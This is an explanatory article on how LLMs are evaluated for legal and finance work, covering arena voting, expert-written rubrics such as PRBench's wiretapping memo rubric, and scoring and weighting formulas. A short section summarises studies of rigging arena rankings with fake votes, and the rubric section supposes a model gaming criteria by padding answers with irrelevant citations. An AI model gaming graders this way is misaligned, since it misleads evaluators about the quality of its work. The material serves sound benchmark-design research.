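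The correction also applies one set of style effects to all voters, so a lawyer who values brevity gets the same adjustment as a teenager who likes emojis. It can only adjust for features that somebody has measured. If most voters don't notice that a memo misreads a statute, the error does not lower the model's rank, with or without style control.

### Dishonest votes

Dishonest votes can also distort a ranking. Two 2025 studies simulated this. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred dishonest votes, added to 1.7 million real ones, could move a model up the ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) put the number at roughly a thousand. Hiding the models' names offers limited protection, because a determined voter can often recognise a model by how it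 writes.

Both teams warned Arena in 2024, before publishing, and neither cast dishonest votes on the real site. Arena already blocked bots, limited how often a person could vote and looked for suspicious users. After working with the second team, it began adding logins and tests to tell people from programs. These measures make an attack considerably more expensive, though Min and colleagues conclude that Arena will need to keep improving them. At the time, Arena knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. The simulations therefore show a weakness but give no reason to think that past rankings were rigged. Companies still have a motive to manipulate the ranking, because they quote their ratings in launch announcements.

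### Expert questions and expert voters

The last criticism is that arena scores aren't based on expert judgment. Arena and Scale AI have tried different ways to bring in more expertise.

Arena Expert, which started in November 2025, keeps only the hardest prompts from expert users, according to Arena's *Studying the Frontier*. Arena says these prompts separate the leading models better than ordinary prompts do. Arena's help page describes Arena Expert as a leaderboard filter, like the rankings for fields of work, so it selects battles by their prompts.

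Such a filter probably does increase the share of expert voters, since visitors vote on the answers to their own prompts. But to ensure that experts vote, a platform must know who its voters are, because a prompt can sound more expert than the person who submits it. For example, a tenant might paste in three paragraphs from a landlord's lawyer and ask for a reply. The prompt is full of legal language, but the tenant may not know whether the cases cited in the reply exist.

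Scale AI knows more about the voters on its Showdown leaderboard. It introduced Showdown with a complaint that other evaluations relied on tech enthusiasts. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), Showdown's voters come from more than 100 countries and are unpaid but get free access to the leading models. They have to verify their identity and may have only one account. They vote during their own conversations. The site occasionally offers a comparison, and a user who accepts sees the current model's next answer beside another model's, with both names hidden.

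According to Scale AI, 57% of these voters have an advanced or professional degree, but they mostly ask everyday questions. Most prompts rate three or lower on a five-point difficulty scale, which means that a high school or undergraduate education is enough to answer them. Even voters with professional training are therefore usually judging answers that don't require it.

Arena Expert uses hard questions, but nobody has checked the expertise of the people asking them. Showdown's voters are educated but mostly ask easy questions. An expert ranking of legal memos would need lawyers to vote on legal questions in their own field, with enough time to check the answers.

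A preference ranking seems to depend on who votes. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 580,000 Showdown prompts and 100,000 battles. They found that people's professions influence what they ask (lawyers, for instance, use the models heavily for drafting) and which models they prefer. These differences in preference are evidence against pooling everyone's votes.

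Arena's Peter Gostev (2026), in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, lists satisfying expert users among the things models still do badly despite their rising benchmark scores. An arena rank and a score on professional tasks can diverge widely, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-5. On the hardest PRBench tasks, either GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro came first in both law and finance, but Showdown users consistently ranked GPT-5 well below other models (Gu, 2025). (GPT-5 Chat, which led Showdown at its launch, is a different model.) Most Showdown voters weren't asking for professional work, so the ranking isn't evidence that they can't recognise it when it's good. PRBench also ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while Showdown's stated practice is to use a model's default setting.

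Showdown's data on Anthropic's Claude models suggest the easy questions are part of the explanation. Scale AI compared versions of the same models with and without extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts, but those prompts were too rare to raise their overall ranking.

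## How experts write the criteria

PRBench hires experts to write down what a good answer contains, while Arena Expert and Showdown have to find expertise among their voters. PRBench's scores therefore depend on how well the experts write these criteria. Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 experts. The lawyers have a law degree, and the finance professionals have a master's degree, a CFA (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years of experience. Everyone had to pass a résumé check and a qualifying test.

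### From a lawyer's question to a released rubric

PRBench's task writers submit questions that they or their colleagues would want answered, or that clients ask them, and only on topics they know well. The team discourages exam questions. In 47% of the 500 legal tasks and 26% of the 600 finance tasks, the person asking is not an expert. The wiretapping request is a single message, but in about 30% of tasks the writer first exchanges several messages with an open-weight model, and the rubric covers only the final answer.

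The team also encourages authors to hint at the jurisdiction. The wiretapping request, for example, opens with "In New Hampshire", which helps with writing the rubric as much as with answering the request. States differ on whether everyone in a conversation must consent to a recording, so a lawyer who didn't know the state couldn't write correct criteria.

The author then writes 10 to 30 criteria. Each is a statement about the answer that is either true or false, with a category such as Legal Accuracy or Practical Utility and a whole number of points between −10 and 10. The wiretapping rubric has 23 criteria, when the median for legal tasks is 17. Here are eight of them in shortened form:

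| Criterion | Importance | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe* as the prevailing law in the First Circuit | Critical | +10 |
| States that people have a constitutional right to record police on duty in public | Critical | +10 |
| Recommends dismissing the indictment on First Amendment grounds | Critical | +10 |
| Argues that an indictment that does not plead a knowing mental state is insufficient | Critical | +9 |
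| States that New Hampshire requires both parties to consent to a recording | Important | +7 |
| States that the search was potentially illegal without a warrant | Important | +6 |
| Notes that New Hampshire's wiretapping statute differs from that of Massachusetts | Important | +5 |
| Suggests taking the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion | Slight | +3 |

(The First Circuit is the federal appeals court whose region includes New Hampshire.) The rubric also lists faults that lose a memo points, such as mentioning a case called *State v. Gerring*.

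In PRBench, a second expert in the same field reviews and edits each task and sends the author feedback. An automated procedure checks the criteria against the benchmark's design rules, and the team reads a random sample of tasks by hand. Finally, an independent expert marks each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and writes a short reason. These experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. The released benchmark has 10,264 criteria for finance and 9,092 for law.

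The average rubric has 17.6 criteria, so a rejection rate of 6.1% means about one disputed criterion per task. That is a good result, but the independent experts judged only whether the existing criteria were well constructed, accurate and relevant. The 93.9% is evidence that the rubrics are accurate, but it doesn't show whether they are complete, because the experts couldn't reject a criterion that was never written. It is also easier to accept somebody else's criterion than to think of it. A harder test would have two lawyers separately write rubrics for the same request, and then check whether the same memos score well on both.

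### Five rules for a criterion

PRBench's instructions contain five rules. In the table below, the bad criteria are invented, and the repairs mostly follow the published wiretapping rubric.

| Rule | Bad criterion | Repaired criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | States that New Hampshire lets one party record a conversation without the other's consent | States that New Hampshire requires both parties to consent |
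| Non-overlapping yet complete | Two entries: "States that police have no reasonable expectation of privacy in public" and "Explains that an officer working in public cannot expect privacy" | Keep one entry and use the other for something the list lacks, such as the missing warrant |
| Atomic | Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe* and recommends dismissing the indictment | Two criteria, one for the citation and one for the recommendation |
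| Objective | Makes a persuasive argument about the client's intent | Argues that the client meant to record an illegal search, not to break the wiretapping law |
| Self-contained | Cites the leading First Circuit case on recording the police | Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, 655 F.3d 78 (2011) |

Atomic criteria allow partial credit. A memo that cites *Glik* but never recommends dismissal fails the bundled version but passes half of the repaired one. A grader without legal knowledge can apply self-contained criteria, and in practice the grader is usually an LLM.

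The rules are harder to follow together than one at a time. Splitting an argument into atomic pieces makes it easy to count the same idea twice, and the wiretapping rubric seems to do this. One criterion covers the officer's lack of privacy in a public place such as the driveway. Another gives 8 points for saying that he could not reasonably believe his words there were safe from interception, and a third gives 8 points for the same argument about the inside of the house. A fourth, also worth 8, covers his privacy in both places again, this time for the consent rule. A lawyer could defend some of these as separate legal steps, but a memo that misses the underlying idea will probably fail all four.

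The early criteria refer to "the client" and the later ones to "the user", possibly because a second person added their own list. If so, the review made the rubric more complete but also more repetitive.

One criterion in PRBench's sample finance rubric fits poorly with the rule that criteria should be atomic. The task is about keeping a bank's liquidity above the legal minimum during a market shock. The criterion gives 10 points for naming all four steps to take after an early warning, so an answer that names only three gets none of those points.

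### How other benchmarks divide the work

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, has 48,562 different criteria, more than PRBench. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that 262 physicians worked on it over 11 months. The physicians wrote most of the criteria for a single conversation each, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. It applied 41,180 criteria to 3,474 summaries, or about 12 to each. Of these criteria, 85% were specific to one conversation, and 30% described content that an answer should avoid.

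*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces several of these rubrics. In one conversation, a clinician reports that a patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint and the patient's blood pressure keeps falling. One criterion gives 10 points for telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for help. Another deducts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The assistant that Ravichandran and colleagues tested didn't give this advice, which made a difference of 20 points.

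PRBench's rule against overlap is meant to prevent this doubling. Here it may be deliberate, since one criterion can carry at most 10 points and the omission could kill the patient. Other medical benchmarks are stricter. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians never score a medical claim twice within one task, and they merge or split any criteria where one implies or causes another.

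A criterion that describes a failure to do something also causes a technical problem, because an empty answer meets it. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), whose rubrics are still drafts awaiting physicians' review, tests for this by sending each criterion to the LLM judge with an empty answer. Every verdict must be "not met". *PRBench* avoids the problem by using criteria that describe only things present in an answer, whether good or bad.

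Nvidia's *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) is far smaller, but its writers spent much more time on each task. Thirty-eight professionals wrote its 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Most had a doctorate, an MBA or a related degree with work experience. They could not use language models at any stage and had to justify each criterion in writing. A reviewer approved the request, the rubric and the graded answers in turn, sometimes after several rounds of changes. Each task took its writer 10 to 20 hours. With about 31 criteria per task, that is roughly 20 to 40 minutes per criterion, though the time also covers writing the request and grading three models' answers.

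Reviewers marked 41.4% of ProfBench's criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign of high standards, and it probably is, but it also means that experienced professionals, working slowly and for good pay, often wrote criteria that a reviewer wanted changed. The figure doesn't show that ProfBench's experts wrote worse criteria than PRBench's, because it comes from the middle of the process and PRBench's 93.9% comes from the end.

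ProfBench also requires criteria to be more self-contained than PRBench does, because its LLM judge receives the answer and one criterion but not the original request. The judge therefore could not grade a criterion such as "answers the client's main question".

For ByteDance's XpertBench, an expert submits a request and a reference answer, and Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a rubric from them (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The expert then develops the rubric under three rules similar to PRBench's. Each criterion must cover a single requirement, be clearly true or false, and name the concrete content to look for. At least one other expert checks every criterion and returns faulty ones for revision until none remain. Senior experts also spot-check about 30% of the tasks.

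| Benchmark | Experts | Tasks | Criteria per task (average) | First draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | 182 | 1,100 | 17.6 | Expert |
| HealthBench | 262 | 5,000 | About 12 (in a sample of 3,474) | Physician |
| ProfBench | 38 | 80 | 30.6 | Expert |
| XpertBench | Over 1,000 | 1,346 | 17 | Language model |

Rubrics have no agreed length. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, settled on about 30 criteria per rubric after a pilot in which shorter rubrics missed core content, longer ones spread the score over minor details, and most cases needed between 28 and 32. That is nearly twice PRBench's median, but the numbers are hard to compare because one author may split into three criteria what another writes as one.

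### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Following rules doesn't guarantee a good rubric, and until recently researchers mostly judged rubrics by their results, such as how well a model did after training on them. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in the rubrics themselves. Three experts at the data company Snorkel AI criticised a batch of rubrics in their own words. GPT-5.2 then grouped the criticisms into proposed types of failure, which the experts revised and applied to the next batch. They stopped after four batches (85 rubrics in total), when no new types were appearing.

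The current list has nine failure modes. The table below illustrates each with an invented example for the wiretapping task, and the last column gives the PRBench rule that comes closest to forbidding it.

| Failure mode | Example | PRBench rule |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The memo is well argued" | Objective |
| Ungrounded verification | "Every case cited is real", with no source to check against | Self-contained |
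| Non-atomic | One criterion for the free-speech defence and the intent defence together | Atomic |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about what to do before trial, which is what the lawyer asked | Complete |
| Redundant criteria | Two criteria for the officer's lack of privacy | Non-overlapping |
| Misaligned | "Explains how to appeal a conviction" | Correct |
| Rigid | "Discusses free speech before intent" | None |
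| Hackable | "Cites at least ten cases" | None |
| Miscalibrated weighting | More points for clear headings than for the free-speech defence | None |

PRBench's rules address six of the nine problems. Its procedure partly addresses miscalibrated weighting by having experts choose a criterion's level of importance before its points, but they can still assign the wrong weights. Qi and colleagues compared the points in 48 expert-written rubrics with a panel's ratings of how essential each criterion was. In 10 of the rubrics, less essential criteria tended to get more points.

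Requiring criteria to be objective doesn't stop a model from gaming them. Any two graders would agree on whether a response "cites at least ten cases," but a model can meet that criterion by adding cases that have nothing to do with the client.

Automated checks find some of these faults much more easily than others. In an earlier version of the study, which had eight failure modes, GPT-5.2 labeled 50 rubrics using a prompt that listed the modes. Its labels matched the experts' well for subjective language (an F1 of 0.86) but not at all for hackable rubrics (an F1 of 0). A check like PRBench's should therefore catch vague wording, but it would probably miss a criterion that rewards padding.

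More elaborate measurements help identify what is wrong with a rubric. Qi and colleagues later planted known faults in good rubrics and took 17 measurements of each damaged one. A simple classifier using those measurements named the planted fault 75% of the time, compared with 57% for a language model asked directly and 12.5% for guessing. But merging several criteria into one, which makes a rubric worse, improved a common measurement, the average relevance per criterion, because a bundled criterion touches more of the task. Tuning rubrics to raise that average will therefore produce bundled criteria.

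### Criteria written by models

The failure modes also make it possible to compare rubrics written by people with rubrics generated by models. Qi and colleagues counted how many of each had a given fault:

| Failure mode | Written by people | Generated by models |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded | 42% | 47% |
| Missing criteria | 47% | 37% |
| Redundant | 26% | 23% |
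| Misaligned or rigid | 63% | 20% |
| Hackable | 0% | 13% |

Models write broad, vague criteria. People's criteria are more precise, but they more often require something the request didn't ask for. Neither group is good at covering everything.

These percentages deserve some caution because they could come from samples as small as 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics. The two groups also come from different sources with different kinds of tasks, and neither includes PRBench. The experts' labels agreed reasonably well overall (an average kappa of 0.64), but their raw agreement was lowest on "misaligned or rigid", the category with the most surprising result. Still, the gap in that category is large, and it is plausible because an expert has a particular good answer in mind and can easily write criteria that describe that answer instead of the request.

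A more serious danger is that generated rubrics favour the model that wrote them. Wang and colleagues point to DeepResearch Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro produced both the criteria and the reference answers, then scored more than 48.5 out of 50 on all four dimensions. XpertBench doesn't show the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted some of its rubrics and serves as its judge, but came last of 14 models on the 245 tasks that Liu and colleagues used for testing. The experts' reference answers and revisions may have removed most of the bias, but Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have ranked low because it was one of the older models in the test.

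Generated or reusable criteria take less of experts' time. For *Health-SCORE*, two experts needed only several weeks to check a short set of criteria that applies to many health questions. But general criteria can't contain the answer to a particular question. One such criterion requires a response to "include the correct differential diagnoses", meaning the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, so the grader has to know what those conditions are. PRBench's rules would require the criterion to name them.

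In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) object to hand-written rubrics as subjective and difficult to scale. Their system generates questions and criteria from a clinical guideline and the evidence around it, with citations that a doctor can check. Using a guideline replaces one physician's opinion with the profession's written consensus, which is a gain where a consensus exists. The published sample has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria on lung cancer, but only 7 of the questions are of the hardest type, where the evidence is sparse or conflicting. The system discards cases that the evidence doesn't support at all. Lawyers have no equivalent guideline for most of what clients ask them.

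### Good answers that the list leaves out

The most common objection to rubrics is that a fixed list penalises valid answers its author did not expect. Qi and colleagues treat this as a fault of particular rubrics, which they call "rigid". Their example is a request for Python code that reads a spreadsheet file. The rubric should check that the code works, including on awkward input, but should not require a particular software library when several could do the job.

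The wiretapping rubric contains a criterion of the kind they warn about. It gives 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a case from Massachusetts. In *Gericke v. Begin* (2014), the same court considered the case of a woman charged with wiretapping after she tried to film a traffic stop in New Hampshire. A memo that relied only on *Gericke* would make the same constitutional argument from a case closer to the client's, but would lose the 10 points. A careful lawyer would cite both, so this criterion may not lower good memos' scores much. The criterion that gives 8 points for predicting that the charge will probably be dismissed is harder to defend, because a competent lawyer might decline to predict that.

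Wang and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that criteria can describe what all good answers have in common. They imagine someone who wants a restaurant in New York City for a Tuesday dinner with a vegan friend. Hundreds of restaurants would do, but every good suggestion has to be in the city, open on Tuesday night and able to serve a vegan meal. This approach works whenever whoever writes the criteria can separate the requirements from the solution. It works less well for a legal memo, because much of the memo's quality depends on which arguments the lawyer chooses and how they are ordered. Yang and colleagues argue that lawyers also find it hard to spell out in advance what will persuade them.

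Experts can also list several acceptable solutions in one criterion. PRBench's finance rubric gives 7 points for naming at least two of six ways to time payments, so two answers with no tactic in common can both get full marks on that criterion. An answer with a seventh, equally good tactic still gets no credit for it. Adding "or an equivalent tactic" would fix this, but the grader would then have to decide what counts as equivalent, and the criterion would no longer be fully objective or self-contained. PRBench's rules push experts towards using a fixed list.

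Another option is to choose tasks where the problem rarely arises. PRBench takes a mild step in this direction by encouraging authors to hint at a jurisdiction, which Akyürek and colleagues say makes rubrics less subjective. XpertBench goes much further, with reviewers keeping only requests that have clearly definable success criteria and excluding those that depend on subjective preference. The remaining rubrics grade answers more fairly, but the benchmark then contains less of the work in which professionals are paid to choose among several defensible options.

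## How criteria are weighted and added up into a score

To set a criterion's points, PRBench's experts first choose one of six levels of importance and then a whole number within that level's range.

| Level | Points | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | Without it, the answer does not adequately address the request |
| Important | +4 to +7 | It makes the answer deeper, more accurate or more complete, but an answer can be acceptable without it |
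| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | It is a nice extra |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | It is a minor problem or an irrelevant tangent |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | It is a significant error, but the answer is still broadly valid |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | It makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

Akyürek and colleagues expect the numbers to be less noisy and more consistent if rubric writers think about each criterion's level of importance first. That is probably true, although the writers didn't always keep to the range for each level. For example, two criteria labeled "important" in the sample finance rubric carry 9 and 8 points.

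The level assigned to a criterion can greatly affect the score. The wiretapping rubric classes any mention of pretrial motions, such as suppression of evidence, as critically detrimental, so a memo that mentions them loses at least 8 points. Yet a careful defence lawyer might well mention suppression, because the lawyer's question was about pretrial strategy after a warrantless search. The rubric's author may have thought that these motions distract from the free-speech defence.

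### The rubric score

Once a grader has marked every criterion as met or not met, PRBench adds up the points of the criteria that the answer meets, including the negative ones. It then divides by the total of the positive points:

rubric score = points earned / positive points available

Here is an invented rubric for the wiretapping request, applied to a memo that gives good legal arguments and one piece of terrible advice:

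| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that people may record police in public | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Recommends a motion to dismiss the indictment | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Points out that the officer had no warrant | +5 | No | 0 |
| Suggests talking to the prosecutor first | +3 | No | 0 |
| Advises the client to delete the video | −8 | Yes | −8 |
| Total | | | 10 |

The positive points add up to 26, so the memo scores 10/26, or 0.38. Without the advice to delete the video, it would score 18/26, or 0.69. A memo containing only that advice would score −8/26, or −0.31.

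A model's overall score is the average over all tasks, with a floor at zero:

model score = max(0, average rubric score)

PRBench applies the floor of zero only after averaging the task scores. A model that scores 0.60, 0.30 and −0.31 on three tasks therefore averages 0.20. If PRBench replaced the negative score with zero first, the average would be 0.30, and a harmful memo would lower it no more than a blank page would. PRBench took this scoring method from HealthBench.

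### Rewording a fault

An author could also rewrite the fault in the invented rubric as a positive criterion, "does not advise the client to delete the video", worth 8 points. The memo fails this criterion, so it earns 18 points out of 34 instead of 10 out of 26. Its score rises from 0.38 to 0.53, although the memo hasn't changed and still loses 8 points for the advice.

The min-normalised score removes this effect by measuring how far an answer is from the worst possible one:

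min-normalised score = (points earned − lowest possible total) / (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

With the original wording, the lowest possible total is −8 and the highest is 26. The memo gets (10 + 8) / (26 + 8), which is 18/34, or 0.53. With the new wording, the totals run from 0 to 34 and the result is again 18/34. Rewording any fault adds the same number of points to every answer's total and to the lowest and highest possible totals, so the differences in the formula stay the same, and so does the score.

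One drawback of min-normalisation is that a blank page scores above zero, because it incurs no penalties. On the invented rubric, its rubric score is 0 but its min-normalised score is 8/34, or 0.24.

Min-normalising can also change which model comes first. It never changes the order of two answers to the same task, because it only stretches and shifts the scale. But it compresses the scale more on tasks with large penalties, so differences on those tasks count for less in the average. In this invented example, the first task's rubric has no negative criteria, and the second's has penalties that add up to half its positive points:

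| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1, rubric score | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Task 2, rubric score | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Average rubric score | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Task 1, min-normalised | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Task 2, min-normalised | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Average min-normalised score | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Model B's lead on the second task shrinks from 0.12 to 0.08, which is enough to put model A ahead overall.

PRBench uses the ordinary rubric score for its main results and the min-normalised score for separate categories of criteria, such as legal accuracy. It needs the second score because some rubrics have only negative criteria in a category, which leaves the ordinary formula with no positive points to divide by.

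### How weights can reverse an order

Suppose two other memos on the wiretapping case both avoid the bad advice. The first explains the right to record police and recommends a motion to dismiss. The second doesn't mention the right to record but meets the other three positive criteria. With the weights, the first memo wins by 18 points to 16. If every criterion counted the same, the second would win by three to two.

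The weights seem to improve the result here, because the right to record is central to the defence. But the ranking depends on small differences in the weights. Another lawyer might agree about the level of every criterion and still give 8 points instead of 10 for the right to record, and 7 instead of 5 for the missing warrant. The second memo would then win by 18 points to 16. Choosing a level first narrows the range of possible weights, but not enough to decide a close comparison.

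Weights affect scores less when they are similar. The sample finance rubric has 17 criteria worth 124 points in total, and 13 of them carry between 7 and 10 points. If answers met each criterion independently and with the same probability, the correlation between weighted and unweighted scores would be the average weight divided by the root mean square of the weights. For this rubric that is 7.29/7.57, or 0.96. The expert's weights would therefore change the scores only slightly, even though PRBench allows one positive criterion to count ten times as much as another.

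### A leaderboard with different weights

In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) tested how much weights affect a whole ranking. Their benchmark has 100 tasks from the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a merger model in Excel. The rubrics have 150 criteria on average. A criterion is worth 1 point if it is "nice to have", 3 if "minor", 5 if "major" and 10 if "critical", and no criterion subtracts points. An answer's score is the percentage of available points it earns.

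The team ranked nine models, then recalculated the ranking with three other sets of weights:

| Points for the four levels | Kendall's tau | Largest change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.944 | 1 place |
| 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1.000 | None |
| 1, 9, 25, 100 | 1.000 | None |

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the share of pairs that are in the same order in both, minus the share in the opposite order. Nine models make 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.944 means that giving every criterion equal weight reversed just one pair (35/36 − 1/36). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, originally third and fourth with scores of 53.6% and 53.2%, swapped places. The team also tripled the weights in one category of criteria at a time, which either caused the same swap or left the ranking unchanged.

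A ranking can be this stable even if the weights make a real difference to individual answers. Suppose changing the weights moves each answer's score up or down at random, typically by 5 percentage points. The difference between two answers then typically moves by about 7 points, so a 4-point lead on one task would disappear about 29% of the time. Over 100 tasks, most of these changes cancel out, and the difference between two models' averages typically moves by only 0.7 points, so a 4-point lead is safe. But a 0.4-point lead, like Gemini's over Claude, would still disappear about 29% of the time.

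When the weights change, the resulting changes in a model's scores cancel out in its average only if the changes on different tasks are unrelated. If a model consistently does well or badly on one kind of criterion, changing the weight of those criteria changes its average too. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 did better than any other model on criteria about whether the work was ready for a client, and tripling their weights lifted it above Gemini.

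A stable leaderboard is reassuring to someone who wants to know which model is best on average, but much less so to a law firm that uses a rubric to choose between two drafts of one memo, because the firm has no other tasks to average over.

### Weights from pairwise comparisons

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested weights on single answers in *Not All Criteria Matter*. (This is a different group from the one behind JudgmentBench.) They illustrate the problem with equal weights using a question about the capital of France. One answer correctly says Paris. The other names the wrong city but scores higher, because its heading and friendly closing meet two style criteria and only one criterion covers the facts.

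Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, has an LLM compare criteria two at a time:

1. For each pair of criteria, the LLM decides which one matters more for the request, or that neither does. It sees the pair in both orders, and its choice counts only if it is the same both times.
2. A table records the results as ratios. If criterion A beats criterion B, the table says that A should weigh a fixed number of times as much as B, such as twice. If neither wins, the ratio is one.
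3. An algorithm finds the weights that fit the table, using a standard piece of linear algebra called the principal eigenvector.
4. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the LLM repeats them with its earlier answers and reasons in view. The new table replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

If a criterion that beats another should weigh twice as much, and A beats both B and C, which tie with each other, weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 fit the table exactly. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, no weights fit exactly. The first two comparisons imply that A should weigh four times as much as C, but the direct comparison of A with C implies only twice as much. The eigenvector gives a compromise of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. If the three criteria beat each other in a cycle, they get equal weights, just as models in a cycle of votes get equal Bradley–Terry ratings.

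The team tried this on six benchmarks of answer pairs with a known preference. Each method predicted that the answer with the higher rubric score was preferred, and a tie earned half credit. Every method used the same criteria and the same verdicts on them, so only the weights differed. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | LLM assigns weights directly | Less weight for overlapping criteria | Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting |
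|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

The new weights beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. (The paper's headline figure of 5.79% is a relative gain.) Some of the gain may come from breaking ties, which are more common when every criterion counts the same. Asking the LLM to assign all the weights directly helped much less and did slightly worse than equal weights on two benchmarks.

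The fourth column comes from an earlier method that sets weights without regard to importance, giving less weight to criteria that answers tend to meet together. This alone produced almost two thirds of the average gain, which suggests that much of the harm from equal weights comes from counting the same thing several times. Expert weights don't fix this unless the expert notices the overlap and lowers the points, which doesn't seem to have happened with the wiretapping rubric's privacy criteria.

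The gains may be slightly overstated, because the team chose the ratio and the threshold for repeating comparisons separately for each benchmark. When a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the criteria on ResearchQA, the method reduced accuracy from 58.3% to 58.0%.

For professional work, the bigger limitation is that the weights came from an LLM. Yang, Pan and colleagues warn that it may lack the knowledge to judge the importance of criteria in a specialised field such as healthcare, and suggest adding comparisons by experts. A PRBench legal rubric of median length has 17 criteria, so a lawyer would have to compare 136 pairs instead of choosing 17 weights. The experiment also didn't test whether lawyers' own weights identify the better of two memos more often than equal weights, because the team removed any weights that came with the rubrics.

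### Why eight points and not ten?

PRBench defines its levels, but its published rubrics include no reason why a particular criterion gets 8 points instead of 10. The independent experts approved most criteria, but an accurate and relevant criterion can still carry the wrong number of points. Chen and colleagues' complaint that hand-written rubrics are subjective seems to apply to the points at least as much as to the criteria.

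*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more points to less essential criteria. Across all 48, points had an average rank correlation of only 0.195 with how essential each criterion was, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because GPT-5.5 played all five members of the panel that judged what was essential for each task. For a task about emergency heart care, the personas included the medical director of an ambulance service and a cardiologist. When the panel and the author disagreed, the author may have been right. The rubrics also came from GDPval and from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, so the result may not carry over to PRBench.

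BankerToolBench's weights have more support, because at least four bankers had to agree on the criteria and weights for each task. Bankers also reviewed every critical criterion to confirm that work failing it would be unacceptable to share with a client. At first, the committees struggled to agree, and their rubrics "varied haphazardly between similar tasks". The organisers then gave them draft criteria, templates and target weights for each category, so some of the later agreement must come from this shared starting point.

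In *GAPS*, Chen and colleagues tie each element's importance to its clinical consequences. A "must-have" element decides whether the recommendation is correct, a "should-have" element adds the conditions under which it applies, and a "nice-to-have" element adds detail without changing it. Errors range from irrelevant remarks to dangerous advice, such as the wrong dose of a drug. Doctors can still disagree about which group an element belongs in, but these definitions make it clearer what they disagree about than an unexplained weight of 8 would.

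### When small merits outweigh a fatal error

If a benchmark simply adds up the weights, an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the points elsewhere, even if the weights are perfectly chosen. PRBench scores answers this way, even though it defines a critically important criterion as one without which an answer fails to address the request.

The sample finance rubric has four criteria labeled "critically important", worth 10 points each. An answer that missed all four but met every other criterion would score 84/124, or 0.68. Few real answers would fit that pattern, but the score is higher than the best model's average on PRBench's finance tasks, which was 0.51. An answer can also score high despite a serious fault. If an author added a fault worth −10 to this rubric, an otherwise perfect answer with that fault would still score 0.92.

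Aich and colleagues measure the problem with a number they call failure score retention. It is the highest min-normalised score an answer can get if it fails one essential criterion and is otherwise perfect:

failure score retention = 1 − (points of the lightest essential criterion) / (positive points + penalty points)

A high value is bad because it means a response loses little of its score for failing an essential criterion. If the two critical criteria in the invented wiretapping rubric are the essential ones, the lighter is worth 8 points, so the value is 1 − 8/34, or 0.76. The average across 60 expert-written rubrics was 0.950. When the researchers moved weight from essential criteria to the rest, the figure rose as high as 0.996.

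A rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria, all of them essential, has a value of 0.95, so an average of 0.950 doesn't by itself mean that the experts chose bad weights. Most of the effect comes from the length of the rubric. Since no PRBench criterion can be worth more than 10 points, each one counts for less as an expert adds more criteria. The rule that criteria should be atomic makes rubrics longer, so each failure lowers the score by less.

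BankerToolBench's rubrics are so long that failing one critical criterion lowers the score only slightly. In a rubric of average length, which has 150 criteria, the failure would take off only 10 of 457 points, or about 2%, even if the other 149 criteria were all minor. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that work scoring above 95% can still be unfit for a client.

### Gates and pass rules

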